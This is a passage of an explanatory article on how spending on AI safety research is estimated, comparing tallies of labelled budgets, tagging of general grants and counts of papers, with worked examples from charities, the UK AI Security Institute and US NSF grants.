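# How spending on AI safety research is measured: labelled budgets, tagged grants and counts of research output

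## What counts as spending on AI safety research, and how can it be measured?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or escape from human control. Charities, government agencies, universities and AI companies all pay for it, but no official statistic covers their total spending. Governments publish figures on their research budgets, but classify them by a standard list of purposes that has no category for AI. The OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015), a chapter of the handbook that national statisticians use for research and development (R&D), sorts the money under 14 headings such as energy, health and defence. Anyone estimating spending on AI safety has to use other records, and the result depends heavily on which records they choose and how they define "safety".

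Funders need such a figure to see where money is short. Some scientists have also proposed a target. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into a list of open research problems and into ensuring safe and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024; TIME had reported the same demand from an earlier version by 24 experts. In a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, participants called for the same minimum from leading AI developers and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion" (IDAIS, 2023).

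Neither document proposes a way to check whether anyone complies, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does not provide one either. It grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, including technical safety research and support for outside safety researchers, but no indicator's name refers to the share of R&D money that goes to safety.

The wording of the target is also open to argument. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as comparable to what funders spend on AI capabilities, which is true only if another large part of the budget goes to neither safety nor capabilities, or if they use "comparable" loosely. Their evidence that safety is short of resources is an estimate that it accounts for 1–3% of AI publications, which is a share of papers rather than money. Newer counts of papers can give quite different results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used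 a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, and put safety's share at 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. None of these percentages measures spending. Training a large model can cost far more than a typical safety paper, so safety's share of papers could rise while its share of money fell.

### One grant, three methods

Analysts can estimate spending on AI safety research in three ways, and a hypothetical grant shows how they differ. Suppose that in October 2024 a national science agency awards a university group $600,000 over three years to build image recognition that still works in fog, glare and snow. The money comes from the agency's computer vision programme, so it is a general grant, meaning one from a programme not named for AI safety, whatever the project studies.

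The simplest method is a tally, which adds up the budgets that funders announce as AI safety spending (labelled budget lines) and the grants of charities known for funding safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of funders with their 2025 giving and 2026 plans, contains figures that could go into a tally. Its eleven rows are all private organisations. The fog grant would not appear in such a list, and adding every government programme with "AI safety" in its name would still miss it, because the agency filed the project under computer vision.

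Tagging starts from the agency's full portfolio of grants. Analysts mark each project as safety research or not, either by hand, with a list of keywords or with a trained classifier, and add up the money for the marked projects. Whether this catches the fog grant depends on its abstract and the tagging rules. A keyword list that includes "robustness" probably would, but one limited to "AI safety" and "alignment" (making a system's goals match what people intend) probably would not, since computer vision researchers rarely describe their work in those words. If the project is marked, the whole $600,000 usually enters the total, even if the group spends half its time on ordinary gains in accuracy.

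The last method, an output-based indicator, measures what research produces, chiefly papers. The group in the example publishes its main result in the autumn of 2026, two years after the award. A classifier marks the paper as safety research, and the count for 2026 goes up by one, but the count does not show how much was spent. The paper's funding acknowledgement, which names who paid for the work, will probably mention the agency but will not normally give an amount. Such delays between funding and publication seem to be common in the field. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a timeline of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, found that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years.

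Statisticians who measure spending on any kind of research face a similar choice between reading funders' budgets and surveying the institutions that do the research. The OECD generally prefers surveys, which accurately measure what institutions spent. But surveys take time, and a laboratory cannot always say which policy aim its government money was meant for. Budgets are quicker to use and show the aim, but they give less detail about what happened to the money afterwards.

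The same OECD chapter distinguishes a research project's purpose, which is the funder's reason for paying, from its content, which is what the researchers study. In the chapter's example, a defence ministry finances a fuel cell project to power remote military posts. The content is partly energy research, but the OECD classifies the project under defence because that was the funder's main objective. A tally likewise counts money as safety spending if the funder meant it for safety, whereas tagging usually goes by content. This difference helps explain why the two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The fog grant, for example, has safety content, at least on some definitions, but the agency never declared a safety purpose.

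Both methods miss some of the cost. The professor who leads the group may draw a salary from the university's block grant, which is government money that the university can spend largely as it likes. The OECD notes that budget documents alone do not show how much of a block grant goes to research. They also do not show how much goes to AI safety research.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Better records would not settle whether the fog grant belongs in the total, because that depends on how AI safety is defined. The narrow definition covers only research on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or human extinction. It would exclude research on a vision system that misreads road signs in the snow. People who tally charitable funders' grants tend to use a definition like this. They leave out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market,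 on the grounds that other funders already support that work.

The broad definition covers research on making any AI system work as intended without harmful side effects. Its most carefully specified version comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which needed a definition to count safety papers. ETO defines AI safety research as work focused on ensuring that AI systems do their intended jobs "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". The definition mentions real-world conditions because a system in use may receive data unlike anything in its training, or people may try to fool it.

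ETO's guidance for borderline cases is more informative than the definition itself. The following topics normally count:

- robustness, including deliberately misleading inputs, noisy data and conditions that differ from those in training
- explainability, meaning methods that let people understand why a system produced a given output
- unwanted bias in AI systems or in their training data
- alignment with human values and intentions, and the monitoring and control of AI systems
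- testing of systems in the setting where people will use them

ETO does not count most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Research on public policy is "less likely" to count, even when it discusses AI safety, because it generally deals with the incentives of other actors rather than how to build a safer system. ETO also excludes theoretical arguments about what fairness is, research agendas, and the use of AI against problems that exist independently of it, such as crime or computer intrusion. A method that improves accuracy in general would probably not count either. The fog grant would count, although ETO is more suspicious of papers that rely heavily on benchmark scores.

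Some of the narrow field falls outside the broad one as ETO defines it. Someone worried about catastrophe may well want to pay for a research agenda, for policy work, or for a study of how the mass deployment of AI could destabilise governments. ETO gives almost exactly that last topic as an example of what it would exclude, because the harm does not follow directly from the actions of a deployed system. Subtracting the work on bias and road signs from a broad total therefore does not produce a narrow one, because some of the narrow spending was never included in the broad total.

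The choice of definition can determine whether a funder meets the one-third target. For example, a public agency might spend $100 million a year on AI research, including $30 million on ordinary robustness and explainability work and another $6 million on alignment and control. It would meet the target under the broad definition, with 36% spent on safety, but miss it under the narrow one, with 6%. Bengio and colleagues seem to have meant something close to the broad definition, since their list of research problems includes robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works internally) and the reduction of bias, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. But the list also includes tools to defend against AI-enabled influence operations and cyberattacks, some of which ETO would probably leave out. The IDAIS statement, which is largely about extreme risks, calls on developers to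 spend a third of R&D "on AI safety" but does not define what that includes.

### Money promised and money paid

Even after choosing a method and a definition, an analyst has to decide which year a grant belongs to. The usual terms, commitment and disbursement, come from development aid statistics. The OECD's *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* defines a commitment as a firm written obligation with the necessary funds behind it. A disbursement is the release of the money. A commitment can take several years to disburse.

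In the case of the fog grant, the agency signs for the full $600,000 in October 2024 and pays it out as the work proceeds:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | $600,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Disbursement | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

Both rows add up to the same total and both are correct, but the 2024 figure in the first row is twelve times the one in the second. Someone who looked only at commitments could think the agency had stopped paying for the work in 2025. When the payment dates are not public, an analyst can make a reasonable guess by dividing the award evenly across its three years, which gives $200,000 a year.

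Under the aid rules set out in the OECD's *Commitments’ interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022), donors record a multi-year commitment in full in the year they sign it, and record payments in the years they make them. The two should therefore never be compared within a single year. While funding is growing quickly, as it is in AI safety, commitments will exceed payments.

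Governments have used "commitment" to mean different things despite official definitions. The same note found that some countries used it for political pledges, while Australia mostly used it for the budget of planned payments and Norway used it only for the full amount of a signed agreement. Norway thought that anyone measuring a donor's real effort should use disbursements, which leave less room for interpretation.

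AI safety funders have no such rules, and their announcements tend to lead with the largest available number. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) announced that four AI alignment projects would receive up to $165,000 a year from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. If that ceiling applies to each project, the four can receive at most $660,000 a year. Counting the full $1 million as 2026 spending would then overstate that year's funding by more than 50%.

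The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has the same difficulty on a larger scale, and is open about it. Its 2025 column lists grants made by foundations alongside $60 million "directed" by Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors. Longview's 2026 figure is a projection, which the compiler made by doubling the first-half increase in a running total on Longview's website. Some money may also be counted twice, because one funder on the list gives to another. The list is still useful to people looking for grants, its intended readers, but its column totals are not annual spending.

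### Precision and recall

Tagging grants and counting papers both involve sorting many items into safety research and everything else, and both methods produce errors. Two standard measures of these errors are precision, the share of items marked as safety research that really are safety research, and recall, the share of all real safety research that gets marked.

Suppose all projects in a portfolio cost the same and 100 of them are safety research. An analyst labels 80 projects as safety research, but only 60 of them are. Precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The analyst counts the cost of 80 projects instead of 100, so the spending estimate is 20% too low. When projects are similar in size, the estimate roughly equals the true total multiplied by recall and divided by precision.

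Errors can therefore cancel out. If the analyst had marked 100 projects and got the same 60 right, the total would have been exactly correct, even though 40 of the marked projects had nothing to do with safety and 40 real safety projects were missing. This may not matter to someone who only wants the total, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which topics or universities received the money.

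Both measures also depend on how AI safety research is defined. An analyst who marks the fog grant as safety research is right under the broad definition but wrong under the narrow one, so a precision figure means little unless readers know which definition the checkers used.

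## How much do the labelled budgets add up to?

Adding up labelled budgets is usually the quickest of the three methods, because the funders have already done most of the sorting. In January 2025 an independent analyst compiled a tally for 2024 that came to $111.2 million. Before the 2024 grant data existed, someone else had used an earlier version of the same research to project $189 million for that year.

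| 2024, $ million | Earlier projection | Later tally |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 13.2 |
| US National Science Foundation, safety programme | 5 | 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI's grants to outside researchers | – | 9.9 |
| AI Safety Fund | – | 3 |
| Manifund, a crowdfunding platform | – | 1.5 |
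| Other donors | 2 | 1 |
| AI companies' own laboratories | 30 | – |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | 20 | – |
| Total | 189 | 111.2 |

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its row made up 57% of the later tally, so a mistake there could outweigh mistakes in all the small rows.

### How a tally is made

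The analyst first lists the funders, and this step can affect the total more than any other. The later tally used the narrow definition, so it mainly listed charities known for their concern about catastrophic risks, plus a few programmes announced as AI safety funding. It leaves out British government money and the research that AI companies do themselves, but includes OpenAI's grants to outsiders.

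Most of the larger charities publish their grants in downloadable databases, but these are not always complete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found 184 grants for 2025 in the public list of Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, but Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported more than 200 that year for technical safety alone. Some of those may be listed under another fund, and others may never have been made public. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has posted no updates since early 2024. The Future of Life Institute had no summary of its 2024 grants when the analyst was working, so the $5 million in the table is an estimate based on the programmes it had announced.

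Missing a few small grants has little effect on the total. In the data up to 2023, Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average was $1.67 million, so a small number of large grants accounted for most of the money, and missing one of those would make the total seriously wrong.

The analyst then selects the safety grants from each funder's list. The tally counts $13.2 million of the $19.9 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all causes in 2024, and $4 million of the Long-Term Future Fund's $5.4 million. When a whole programme carries a safety label, analysts tend to count all of it without checking individual projects, so they can include work that their own definition excludes. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $10.9 million for eleven projects under the US programme in the table, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The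 projects included monitors for self-driving cars and home robots, stress tests for power systems, and methods for detecting data unlike anything in training. Only two, led from Harvard and UCLA, appear to focus on generative AI. Applying the narrow definition to each project would probably exclude most of that money.

The analyst must also assign each selected grant to a year. OpenAI announced its grants in December 2023, but the tally counts them in 2024. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund announced $10 million in October 2023, and only $3 million of it appears under 2024. Occasionally the analyst has to remove grants from the tally. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave tens of millions of dollars to AI safety in 2022 before the exchange went bankrupt that November. Recipients had to return many of the grants made after 11 August, so the analyst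 excluded all the fund's grants after the start of that month.

All that remains is to remove duplicates and add up the rows. The addition is trivial, but the duplicates are not.

### Why the two totals differ

The projection is $78 million higher than the tally. About $50 million of the difference comes from two rows that the tally leaves out, for the AI companies' laboratories and the UK taskforce. The laboratories figure is a rough estimate based on staff numbers. The taskforce figure, $20 million for 2024, was an assumption with little evidence behind it, because the government had announced £100 million in April 2023 without making clear how many years it would cover.

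The Future of Life Institute accounts for another $25 million of the difference between the projection and the tally. It had received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $600 million on paper. The projection assumed that the institute could sell it for half that and would spend the proceeds evenly over ten years, or $30 million a year. The tally used the grant programmes the institute had announced, which came to $5 million a year. A funder's endowment can therefore be a very poor guide to how much it spends.

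The figure for Open Philanthropy fell by $16 million when actual grants replaced an extrapolation from earlier years. Programmes that the projection had not listed, chiefly OpenAI's, offset some of these reductions.

Neither total is a good measure of all safety research in 2024. The projection has wider coverage, but its figures are less well supported than the tally's, which come mostly from grants that readers can look up. The tally leaves out at least one large public funder.

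### Money that appears twice

Duplicates usually come from regranting, in which one funder gives money to another, which then gives it to researchers. About 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. If the share was similar in 2024, about $1.6 million of the fund's $4 million was Open Philanthropy money. The American programme has the same problem. NSF describes it as a partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz set up. The plan was to spend $20 million over two years, including $5 million ($2.5 million a year) from Open Philanthropy.

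If Open Philanthropy's own row includes these gifts, the tally counts about $4 million twice, or a little under 4% of the total. The earlier projection seems to have accounted for this, since it explicitly excluded Open Philanthropy's money from the Long-Term Future Fund's row and entered only $5 million for NSF.

Budgets can also overlap across years. If a charity gives $3 million to a regranting fund in 2023 and the fund passes it on in 2024, each year's total looks correct on its own, but adding the two years together counts the $3 million twice.

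Recipients also publish totals, and these overlap almost completely with the funders' figures. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the commitments that the research organisation FAR.AI received during 2025, and names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An unofficial copy of the grant record, in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, shows a grant of $28,675,000 from Coefficient Giving in September 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $919,000. Together these come to $29.6 million, so adding FAR.AI's announcement to the funders' totals would count nearly all the money it reports twice. It would also count three years of funding as one, because the Coefficient Giving grant runs for three years, at about $9.6 million a year.

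The AI Safety Fund, which pools money from several donors, also supports FAR.AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, those donors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences also supports FAR.AI directly, and Tallinn does so through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An analyst who lists some funders by donor and others by fund will struggle to separate these routes. The simplest remedy is to record money only once, either when it leaves the original donor or when it reaches the researchers. The second is better for measuring research, because regranting funds may hold money for years or spend part of it on their own staff.

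### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Funding has grown so quickly that the 2024 tally is now mainly useful as an example of the method. Even that year's total is uncertain, because it depends on which figure is used for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. The charity's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them), while its CEO's letter gives $46 million for technical safety alone. The tally used $63.6 million. Replacing that with the charity's higher or lower figure would change the 2024 total from $111 million to about $216 million or $94 million, respectively.

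| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety only | $46m | $157m | not yet published |
| Coefficient Giving, with security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $19.9m | $34.3m | $20–40m planned |
| UK AI Security Institute (financial years from April) | – | £66m | £60m |

Spending on technical safety also grew faster, more than tripling between 2024 and 2025 while spending on the wider category roughly doubled. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives a third figure for 2025, $400 million, which is the sum of the charity's public grants from two of its funds. One of those funds covers global catastrophic risks in general.

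The billion for 2026 consists of commitments. In August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. If both count towards 2026, they add $138 million to that year's commitments but pay out only about $58 million a year. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that will need time to hire before it can spend that much.

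Forecasts can go out of date within months. In March 2026 the charity's CEO warned in a letter that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because staff might concentrate on setting up new organisations. By the end of August the charity was on course to almost triple its AI giving.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's total needs a different correction, because some of the money was conditional when the fund announced it. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million, but $9.71 million of this, more than a quarter, is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give money to the same organisation. Some of the remaining grants could also fall through for practical reasons.

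The UK's science and technology ministry allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). The institute tests advanced AI systems and funds research on their risks. At $1.30 to the pound, its 2025/26 budget is about $86 million, more than Open Philanthropy's total in the 2024 tally. The ministry warns that its figures are a guide and may differ from its final spending.

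Headlines can make a budget cut look like growth. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* included "£240 million for the AI Security Institute". That is £60 million a year for four years, which is 9% less than the year before, even without allowing for inflation. In a footnote, the ministry describes the money as enough to maintain current operations.

The institute also runs grant programmes, and it is not clear how much of their funding comes from its budget. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported £4 million for the first phase of the institute's Systemic Safety Grants and £8.5 million overall. The UK government later announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, also led by the institute, and several governments, companies and charities fund the £15 million Alignment Project. Some of this money presumably comes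 out of the institute's £60–66 million a year. Some may come from the national research funding agency, which has its own line in the ministry's table and helped to launch the systemic safety programme. Adding all these grants to the institute's budget could therefore count some money twice.

With these reservations, the labelled money for 2025 adds up to roughly $380–580 million, excluding what AI companies spend internally. Coefficient Giving's technical grants, the AI share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants (about $29 million) and the UK institute come to about $270 million, or about $470 million using the wider figures for the two charities. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists another $106 million from Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund, some of which may duplicate other rows. The $111 million figure for 2024 leaves out the UK and uses a narrower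 count for Open Philanthropy, so the difference between the two totals does not show that funding quadrupled.

### Research, policy, training and running costs

Much of this money does not pay for research. Technical safety received $157 million (45%) of Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. The rest went to security and fieldbuilding, which are not research themselves but can support it.

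The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are harder to separate because the fund does not sort them by type of work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) partly sorted them by hand, using the websites of all 89 recipients to assign each to one or two causes. Counting only organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI gave a minimum of $28.2 million, and including every organisation that did some AI work gave a maximum of $30.6 million. These totals cover AI work broadly, including $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, neither of which a research budget would normally include. A strict count of research would be lower, perhaps much lower.

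Most of the fund's grants are also for general support, which the recipient can spend as it likes. If an organisation does research, lobbying and public education, an outsider would need its accounts to find out how it divided the money. FAR.AI's new funding, for example, will pay for a larger technical team, but also for a governance division, fellowships for more than 20 people a year and additional workshops. Counting the whole amount as technical research will overstate how much is spent on that research.

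Counting only researchers' salaries would make the total too low. Research also needs offices, computing and administrators, so these running costs should be included if they support research. Training is harder to classify because fellows often carry out supervised projects and publish the results, whereas a career advice service or an introductory course produces no research. A reasonable rule is to include research fellowships and the running costs of research teams, and to report policy work, events and general training separately. However, few funders publish enough detail for anyone to apply this rule consistently.

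### The US federal budget

The US federal government reports its spending on AI research but has no separate line for AI safety, so American public spending on safety is hard to tally.

The figures come from NITRD, a programme that coordinates computing research across federal agencies and reports to Congress every year. It divides this research into twelve categories, including AI, cybersecurity, robotics, large-scale data and computing infrastructure. Agencies record each project under its main emphasis and separately report how much AI work falls under categories other than AI.

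NITRD reports a request of $3,316.1 million for AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, with $1,954.5 million in the AI category and the remaining 41% under other headings. For example, machine vision methods are in the AI category, but work on robots is under robotics. Safety topics can also be split across categories. NITRD's examples of core AI research include attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals, but it places broader cybersecurity research elsewhere.

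NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists $1,834.0 million for the AI category in the budget request for the 2026 fiscal year. It lists another $988.8 million for AI work in other categories, which is 35% of the AI total. None of the twelve categories is for safety, and no table gives an amount for AI safety. The closest match is a paragraph headed "Security and resilience of AI systems", which has no funding figure.

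The $988.8 million of AI research under other headings should not be counted as safety spending. The National Institutes of Health account for $576.3 million of it, mostly in large-scale data and computing. Robotics and cybersecurity, where safety projects seem more likely, together contain $91.9 million of AI work, much of which will be unrelated to safety.

Labelled programmes do not show up in these tables either. NSF reported $550 million in the AI category for 2024, and its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme would make up less than 2% of that even if all of it were included. The tables could list safety spending separately. The same supplement has a separate table for wireless networking, and NITRD publishes a breakdown for the National AI Research Institutes because a 2020 law requires it. Congress could require a safety line in the same way, although agencies would need a common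 definition to fill it in.

### When the label changes

Labels also change with political priorities. The British institute was called the AI Safety Institute when it opened its systemic safety programme in late 2024. Computer Weekly described the programme as covering research on deepfakes, misinformation and failures of AI in sectors such as healthcare. The government has since renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, and its Challenge Fund invites researchers who study "AI security threats", including the failure of critical systems and the misuse of AI.

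The AI Security Institute's work continues, but the ministry's current budget table does not contain the term "AI safety", so someone searching for it might wrongly conclude that Britain had stopped funding the subject. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, a page announcing 20 grants, still calls the programme "Systemic AI Safety Grants". Following organisations from year to year is therefore safer than searching for words, though an analyst should still check whether the work has changed along with the name. This also applies to charities, since the name of Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, does not mention safety.

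In the United States the change is harder to follow. When NSF announced its awards, its director called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI". The word "safety" does not appear in the AI section of the 2026 federal supplement, which has a heading for "AI security and resilience". The research NITRD lists under that heading includes the interpretability, controllability and steerability of AI systems, all of which are central to safety on the narrow definition. It also includes defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, much of which would fall outside ETO's definition. Even if NITRD published an amount for the heading, it would include some spending that is not on safety and leave out safety projects filed elsewhere.

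## How much safety work is paid for by general grants?

A tally of labelled budgets leaves out the safety research that universities do with general grants. A corrected estimate for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) suggests that its general grants pay for roughly twice as much safety research as its safety programmes do, but only on a broad definition of safety. Before correction, the ratio was between four and six to one. On a narrow definition, the general grants may pay for no more than a few million dollars of safety research a year.

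### Why so much of the work has no label

Research agencies mostly leave the choice of topic to researchers. An agency opens a programme in machine learning or robotics, professors propose projects, and reviewers choose among them. Safety proposals compete with proposals for faster or more accurate systems, and the agency records the funded projects under that programme.

Labelled programmes are also much too small to fund everyone who works on AI safety. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme announced eleven projects, averaging about $1 million each. A researcher who studies robustness has far more chances of funding in the agency's general computing programmes, and so has little reason to wait for a labelled one.

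NSF tells Congress that its AI money supports safety. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's 2023 fiscal year budget request, includes explainability, safety and robustness among the subjects of the agency's basic AI research. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) mentions interpretability, control and robustness in a long list with computer vision, robotics and new kinds of hardware. Neither document gives an amount for any of these topics.

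Other general funding supports research students. NSF planned to spend $433 million on graduate research fellowships in fiscal 2025, and a fellow may settle on a thesis topic only after the fellowship has started. Doctoral centres work in a similar way. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, announced £117 million for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. Their subjects range from health and agriculture to defence and "responsible and trustworthy AI". An analyst could classify the finished theses, but a British doctorate of this kind takes about four years, so the results would come long after the money was paid out.

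Spending on shared computing is even harder to divide. NSF supports Frontera, a supercomputer that serves many sciences as well as AI, and committed $5 million over five years to CloudBank, which helps academics use commercial cloud services. An analyst could find the safety share of either only by knowing how much computing time each project used. Even a perfect classification of project grants would miss this spending, as it would miss universities' block grants.

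### A hand-sorted sample of NSF grants

*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organisation, tries to measure what general grants fund. It examines how much of NSF's AI money supports "trustworthy AI", the term US government strategies use for systems that are safe, reliable, interpretable, robust and free of harmful biases, and that protect privacy. This is similar to the broad definition of AI safety but also includes privacy.

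FAS searched NSF's public database of awards for nine terms, including "AI", "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". It looked only at awards from the directorate for computer and information science and engineering, NSF's main funder of AI research. The search returned about 1,000 awards for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. Many had little to do with AI, because FAS had deliberately searched broadly and planned to remove irrelevant awards later.

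It then gave every award a random number, took the 100 with the lowest numbers in each year, and read the titles and abstracts of all 500. It assigned each grant a main research direction and, where the grant seemed to have several aims, a second and third. Four of the directions counted as trustworthy AI: robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. The others were "capabilities", for work that makes AI systems more competent, and "applications", for projects that use existing AI methods in another field such as climate science. It discarded grants that were not about AI.

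For example, a project to beat the best score on a vision benchmark would count as capabilities, and one to stop a vision system from relying on misleading patterns would count as robustness. FAS also classified university computing clusters as capabilities. This is a defensible way to handle shared equipment, but it counts none of the cost as safety spending, even when safety researchers use the equipment.

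| Research direction | Share of the directorate's AI grant money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% |
| Interpretability | about 2% |
| Fairness | about 2% |
| Privacy | under 1% in 2018, 5–6% in 2022 |
| Any of the four as the main aim | 10–15% |
| Any of the four as at least a partial aim | about 18% |

The gap between the last two rows comes from grants with mixed aims. A grant for a method that performs better and is easier to interpret would have capabilities as its main direction and interpretability as its second, so it would count toward the 18% but not the 10–15%. How much of such a grant to count as safety work is a matter of convention.

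FAS gives two slightly different sets of figures for privacy. Its summary gives a rise from 0.1% to about 5%, while the body of the study gives a rise from under 1% to over 6%, which would make privacy the largest of the four directions in 2022. If the other three directions had held steady at about 10% between them, an extra five or six points for privacy would have raised the total from about 10% to about 16%. Yet FAS found no trend in the total, so the other directions must have varied enough to obscure the increase, which is quite likely in samples of this size.

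### From a percentage to dollars

FAS puts NSF's programmes devoted to trustworthy AI at around $20 million a year, against nearly $800 million for all its AI research. Tagged grants make up 10–15% of that larger figure, or roughly $80–120 million, which is four to six times the labelled total. A tally of labelled programmes would apparently miss at least three-quarters of the money.

This calculation is seriously flawed because the percentage comes from the computing directorate, while the $800 million covers the whole agency. NSF reports that the directorate accounted for only $344.0 million of the agency's $701.8 million in AI spending in fiscal 2021. The rest went through directorates for engineering, mathematics and physics, education and other fields. The 2026 edition of NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* shows a similar split for fiscal 2024, with computing accounting for $342.2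 million of $635.7 million.

The $800 million also looks high. The Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories, cites a federal report that puts NSF's AI research at $654 million in fiscal 2022. The choice of base changes the answer considerably:

| Base for the calculation | AI spending | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency, FAS's round figure | $800m | $80m | $120m |
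| Whole agency, fiscal 2021 | $702m | $70m | $105m |
| Whole agency, fiscal 2022, federal report | $654m | $65m | $98m |
| Computing directorate only, fiscal 2021 | $344m | $34m | $52m |

Only the last row applies the percentage to the kind of grants that FAS sampled. Its $34–52 million is a reasonable lower bound for NSF as a whole. The true figure is probably higher, because the engineering directorate supports robotics and some of that work must concern safety. The whole-agency figures are closer to an upper bound, because there is no good reason to assume that education grants, or grants for AI in physics, contain the same share of trustworthy AI as computer science grants.

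### How much error the sample leaves

Sampling adds more uncertainty. If the true share is 12.5%, the standard error for a random sample of 100 equal-sized grants is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875 ÷ 100, or about 3.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so a single year's estimate could easily fall between 6% and 19%. The real margin is wider, because the 100 include grants that turned out not to be about AI. If half were discarded for that reason, the margin for the remaining 50 would be about nine points either way.

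Pooling all five years cuts the margin of error to about three points with 500 grants, or about four with 250. This makes the five-year average fairly informative, but the figures for single years and single topics are weak. If grants were all the same size, 2% for fairness would be about two grants in each year's sample of 100. The rise in privacy research might reflect a change from one grant to six.

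Grants also differ greatly in size, which matters because FAS was estimating shares of money. NSF estimates that its average research grant in fiscal 2025 pays $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000. One of its national AI institutes can receive up to $20 million over five years. In a random sample of 99 average grants and one institute receiving the full $20 million, the institute would account for about a quarter of the money. The estimate could depend more on whether the sample included that institute, and how FAS classified it, than on the classification of all the ordinary grants.

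FAS warns that its figures are "neither exact nor conclusive" and depend on individual judgement. It sampled 100 grants a year partly because that was a manageable number to read. It did not expect a sample two or three times larger to produce very different proportions, which seems right for the five-year average.

### What counts as safety, and what the labels already cover

Some of the work in the estimate may not be safety research. ETO's definition, for example, leaves out most privacy research. Removing privacy leaves about 10% of the directorate's AI money, or $34 million. Removing fairness as well leaves only robustness and interpretability, at about 8%, or $28 million.

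The tagged total may also overlap with the labelled programmes. FAS sampled every kind of award in the directorate, so the sample could include grants from NSF's own programme on fairness in AI. In that case, adding the $20 million in labelled funding to the tagged total would count some money twice. At most about half of the $20 million could be counted twice, because Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which accounts for about $10 million of it, began spending in 2023, after the last year in the sample.

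Subtracting up to $10 million from the $34–52 million leaves $24–52 million a year for trustworthy AI research under general grants in the computing directorate. That is 1.2 to 2.6 times the labelled amount. So a tally of NSF's labelled programmes probably misses more than half of this research, but the four-to-six-fold difference is due in large part to multiplying a share of one directorate by the budget of the entire agency.

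### A much lower estimate for the narrow field

The independent analyst who compiled the $111.2 million tally for 2024 also estimated how much safety research universities do without the help of the main safety charities. The estimates ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, with a best guess of about $1 million. Adding $10 million for NSF's labelled programme brought the academic total for 2023 to $11 million.

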